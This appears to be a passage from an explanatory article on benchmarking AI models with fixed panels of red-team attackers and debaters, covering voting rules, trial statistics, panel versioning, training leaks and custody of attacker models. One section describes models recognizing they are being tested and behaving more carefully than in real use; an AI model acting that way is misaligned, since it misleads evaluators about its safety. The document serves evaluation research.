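Votes don't reflect the size of a difference, so the fourth attacker's 45% counts no more than 21% would. This is a serious drawback when one large weakness matters more than several small ones. But it helps when the results are in units that can't sensibly be averaged, such as attack success rates and the hours an attacker needs.

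With three or more defenders, the votes can form a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues favor maximal lotteries, a voting rule that finds a random mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. If one agent wins every head-to-head vote, the rule picks that agent. Adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the outcome. If two separate groups of voters produce the same winner, combining them produces that winner too. Of the nine rules they compared, only maximal lotteries had all three properties.

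The protection against copies covers agents but not voters. If the tester adds three copies of the fourth attacker, Y wins four votes to three. Lanctot and colleagues allow this on purpose, because a tester may want to weight some tasks more than others. A panel's owner would have to remove duplicate attackers by hand.

Most voting rules also assume that every voter has ranked every agent, which may be too expensive if people judge the debates. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for incomplete results. The method rates each agent and adjusts the ratings so that the ranking contradicts as few observed comparisons as possible. In simulated tournaments with noisy results, it came closest to the true ranking of the methods compared when at least 59% of the data was missing. It also ranks an agent first if that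 agent wins every head-to-head comparison, which Elo does not always do. In one example with five votes, C beats both A and B by three votes to two, while A beats B by four to one. Elo rates A and C as equal because each has six votes in total.

None of these rules can recover information that the tester leaves out. If a laboratory publishes the success rate of every attacker against every defender, a reader who disagrees with its scoring rule can apply another.

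### Few trials and few opponents

If an attacker succeeds in 20% of 400 independent trials, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. The 95% margin is about 2 points either way for a rate of 5%, and about 5 points for a rate of 45%.

This holds only if the trials are independent. If the tester makes ten attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the results within a scenario will tend to agree, and the 400 trials may provide little more information than 40 would.

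A defender may be unsafe even if an attacker never succeeds against it in testing. If the attacker's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 trials without a success, the tester can be 95% sure only that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this upper bound. A 1% rate may still be too high if an attacker can make many attempts. The bound also applies only to the attacker tested, and a different one might succeed half the time.

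Having few opponents often causes much more error than having few trials. With 400 trials per attacker, X's average of 15% has a standard error of 0.8 points from the limited number of trials. But if the four attackers are a random sample of those X might face, the spread in their results (5%, 5%, 5% and 45%) gives a standard error of about 10 points. X's lead of 5 points over Y in the plain average is clear for these four attackers, but it is weak evidence about any others. As with the rock-paper-scissors panel, only more opponents would reduce this error.

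The measured worst case tends to be too high, as it was for random play in rock-paper-scissors. All four attackers have a true success rate of 20% against Y, but after 400 trials each, the highest of the four measured rates will be around 22% on average. The tester can correct for this by measuring the worst attacker's success rate again with new trials.

### Storing and renewing the panel

Testers can keep an opponent fixed only if they control a copy of it. A company that hosts a model may update or withdraw it, and testers then can't run new matches against the original version. For example, Khan and colleagues measured their debaters' ratings relative to Claude 2.1, which Anthropic has since retired. Models with downloadable weights are safer choices for both opponents and judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used five such models as judges and published about 900,000 of their verdicts.

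Stored outputs can partly replace running the reference opponent. AlpacaEval stores the baseline's answers, so testers don't need to run the baseline again. This works because the baseline answers each instruction only once. But a stored critique can't be adapted to a new solution, and a stored attack can't be adjusted after a refusal.

The tester should save the whole setup, including the weights and the judge, and give the panel a new version number whenever any part changes. It also helps to keep one frozen defender as a control, because if the attack success rate against it moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. Poor records can make old results unusable. Ota and colleagues couldn't compare their Elo ratings with those from two earlier projects because neither had published the full details of its tournament.

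Panels need new members as models improve. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that a mid-strength baseline is only mid-strength relative to the models under test, so testers have to keep adjusting their choice of baseline. But if all the members change at once, the old and new scores can't be compared. Suppose the old panel's attacks succeeded against last year's defender 20% of the time, and a stronger new panel's attacks succeed against this year's defender at the same rate. The defender has probably improved, but the two figures alone don't show it. If half the members are in both panels, the tester can compare the two defenders on that half. Running last year's defender against the new panel is better still.

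### Leaks and models that recognize the test

A fixed panel becomes less useful once models have trained on its attacks. Published papers may include attack transcripts, and later models may train on them. The developer may also train on logs from its own service, including logs of the test.

To check for leaks, the tester can save each attacker's training recipe and later use it to train a sibling with a different random seed. The two should be about equally strong. If the original attacker now succeeds 5% of the time and the sibling 30%, the defender has probably learned to handle the original's particular attacks. To rule out an ordinary difference between training runs, the tester should also run both attackers against an old defender that can't have seen either.

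A model may also recognize that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would in real use. Unlike a leak, this doesn't require the model to have seen the particular attacks before. Fixed opponents make recognition more likely, since they may reuse the same fictional companies, file names and phrases for years. To check for this, a tester can place the same attack in two settings, one typical of evaluations and one copied closely from ordinary use. If the attack succeeds much more often in the ordinary setting, the panel's scores overstate the model's safety. Similar results in both settings are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognized both as tests.

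### Who should hold the panel

As of late 2026, no laboratory or outside evaluator appears to have published a frozen panel of attackers or debaters for general use, although some may keep one privately. GPT-Red is the closest equivalent in red-teaming, but OpenAI uses it to train its models as well as to grade them. For board games, the open-source library Pgx includes trained agents that anyone can download, and Ota and colleagues used them as fixed opponents in all five of their games. For full-size Go, which Pgx doesn't cover, they used a published checkpoint of ELF OpenGo.

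A strong attacker is harder to share than a Go program. Publishing its weights would help people who want to misuse AI systems, and developers could train against it. If only the developer holds the panel, outsiders can't check whether it has trained against the attackers. An outside evaluator could hold the attackers instead, and publish only the scores and a cryptographic fingerprint of each attacker's files, which would let people verify later that the attacker had not changed. The evaluator could release the weaker attackers once the panel no longer uses them.

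Even under this arrangement, an evaluator who attacks a model through the developer's service leaves every attack in the developer's logs. The evaluator would need either a binding promise that the developer won't train on those logs or a copy of the model to run on its own computers, and developers may be reluctant to provide a copy.
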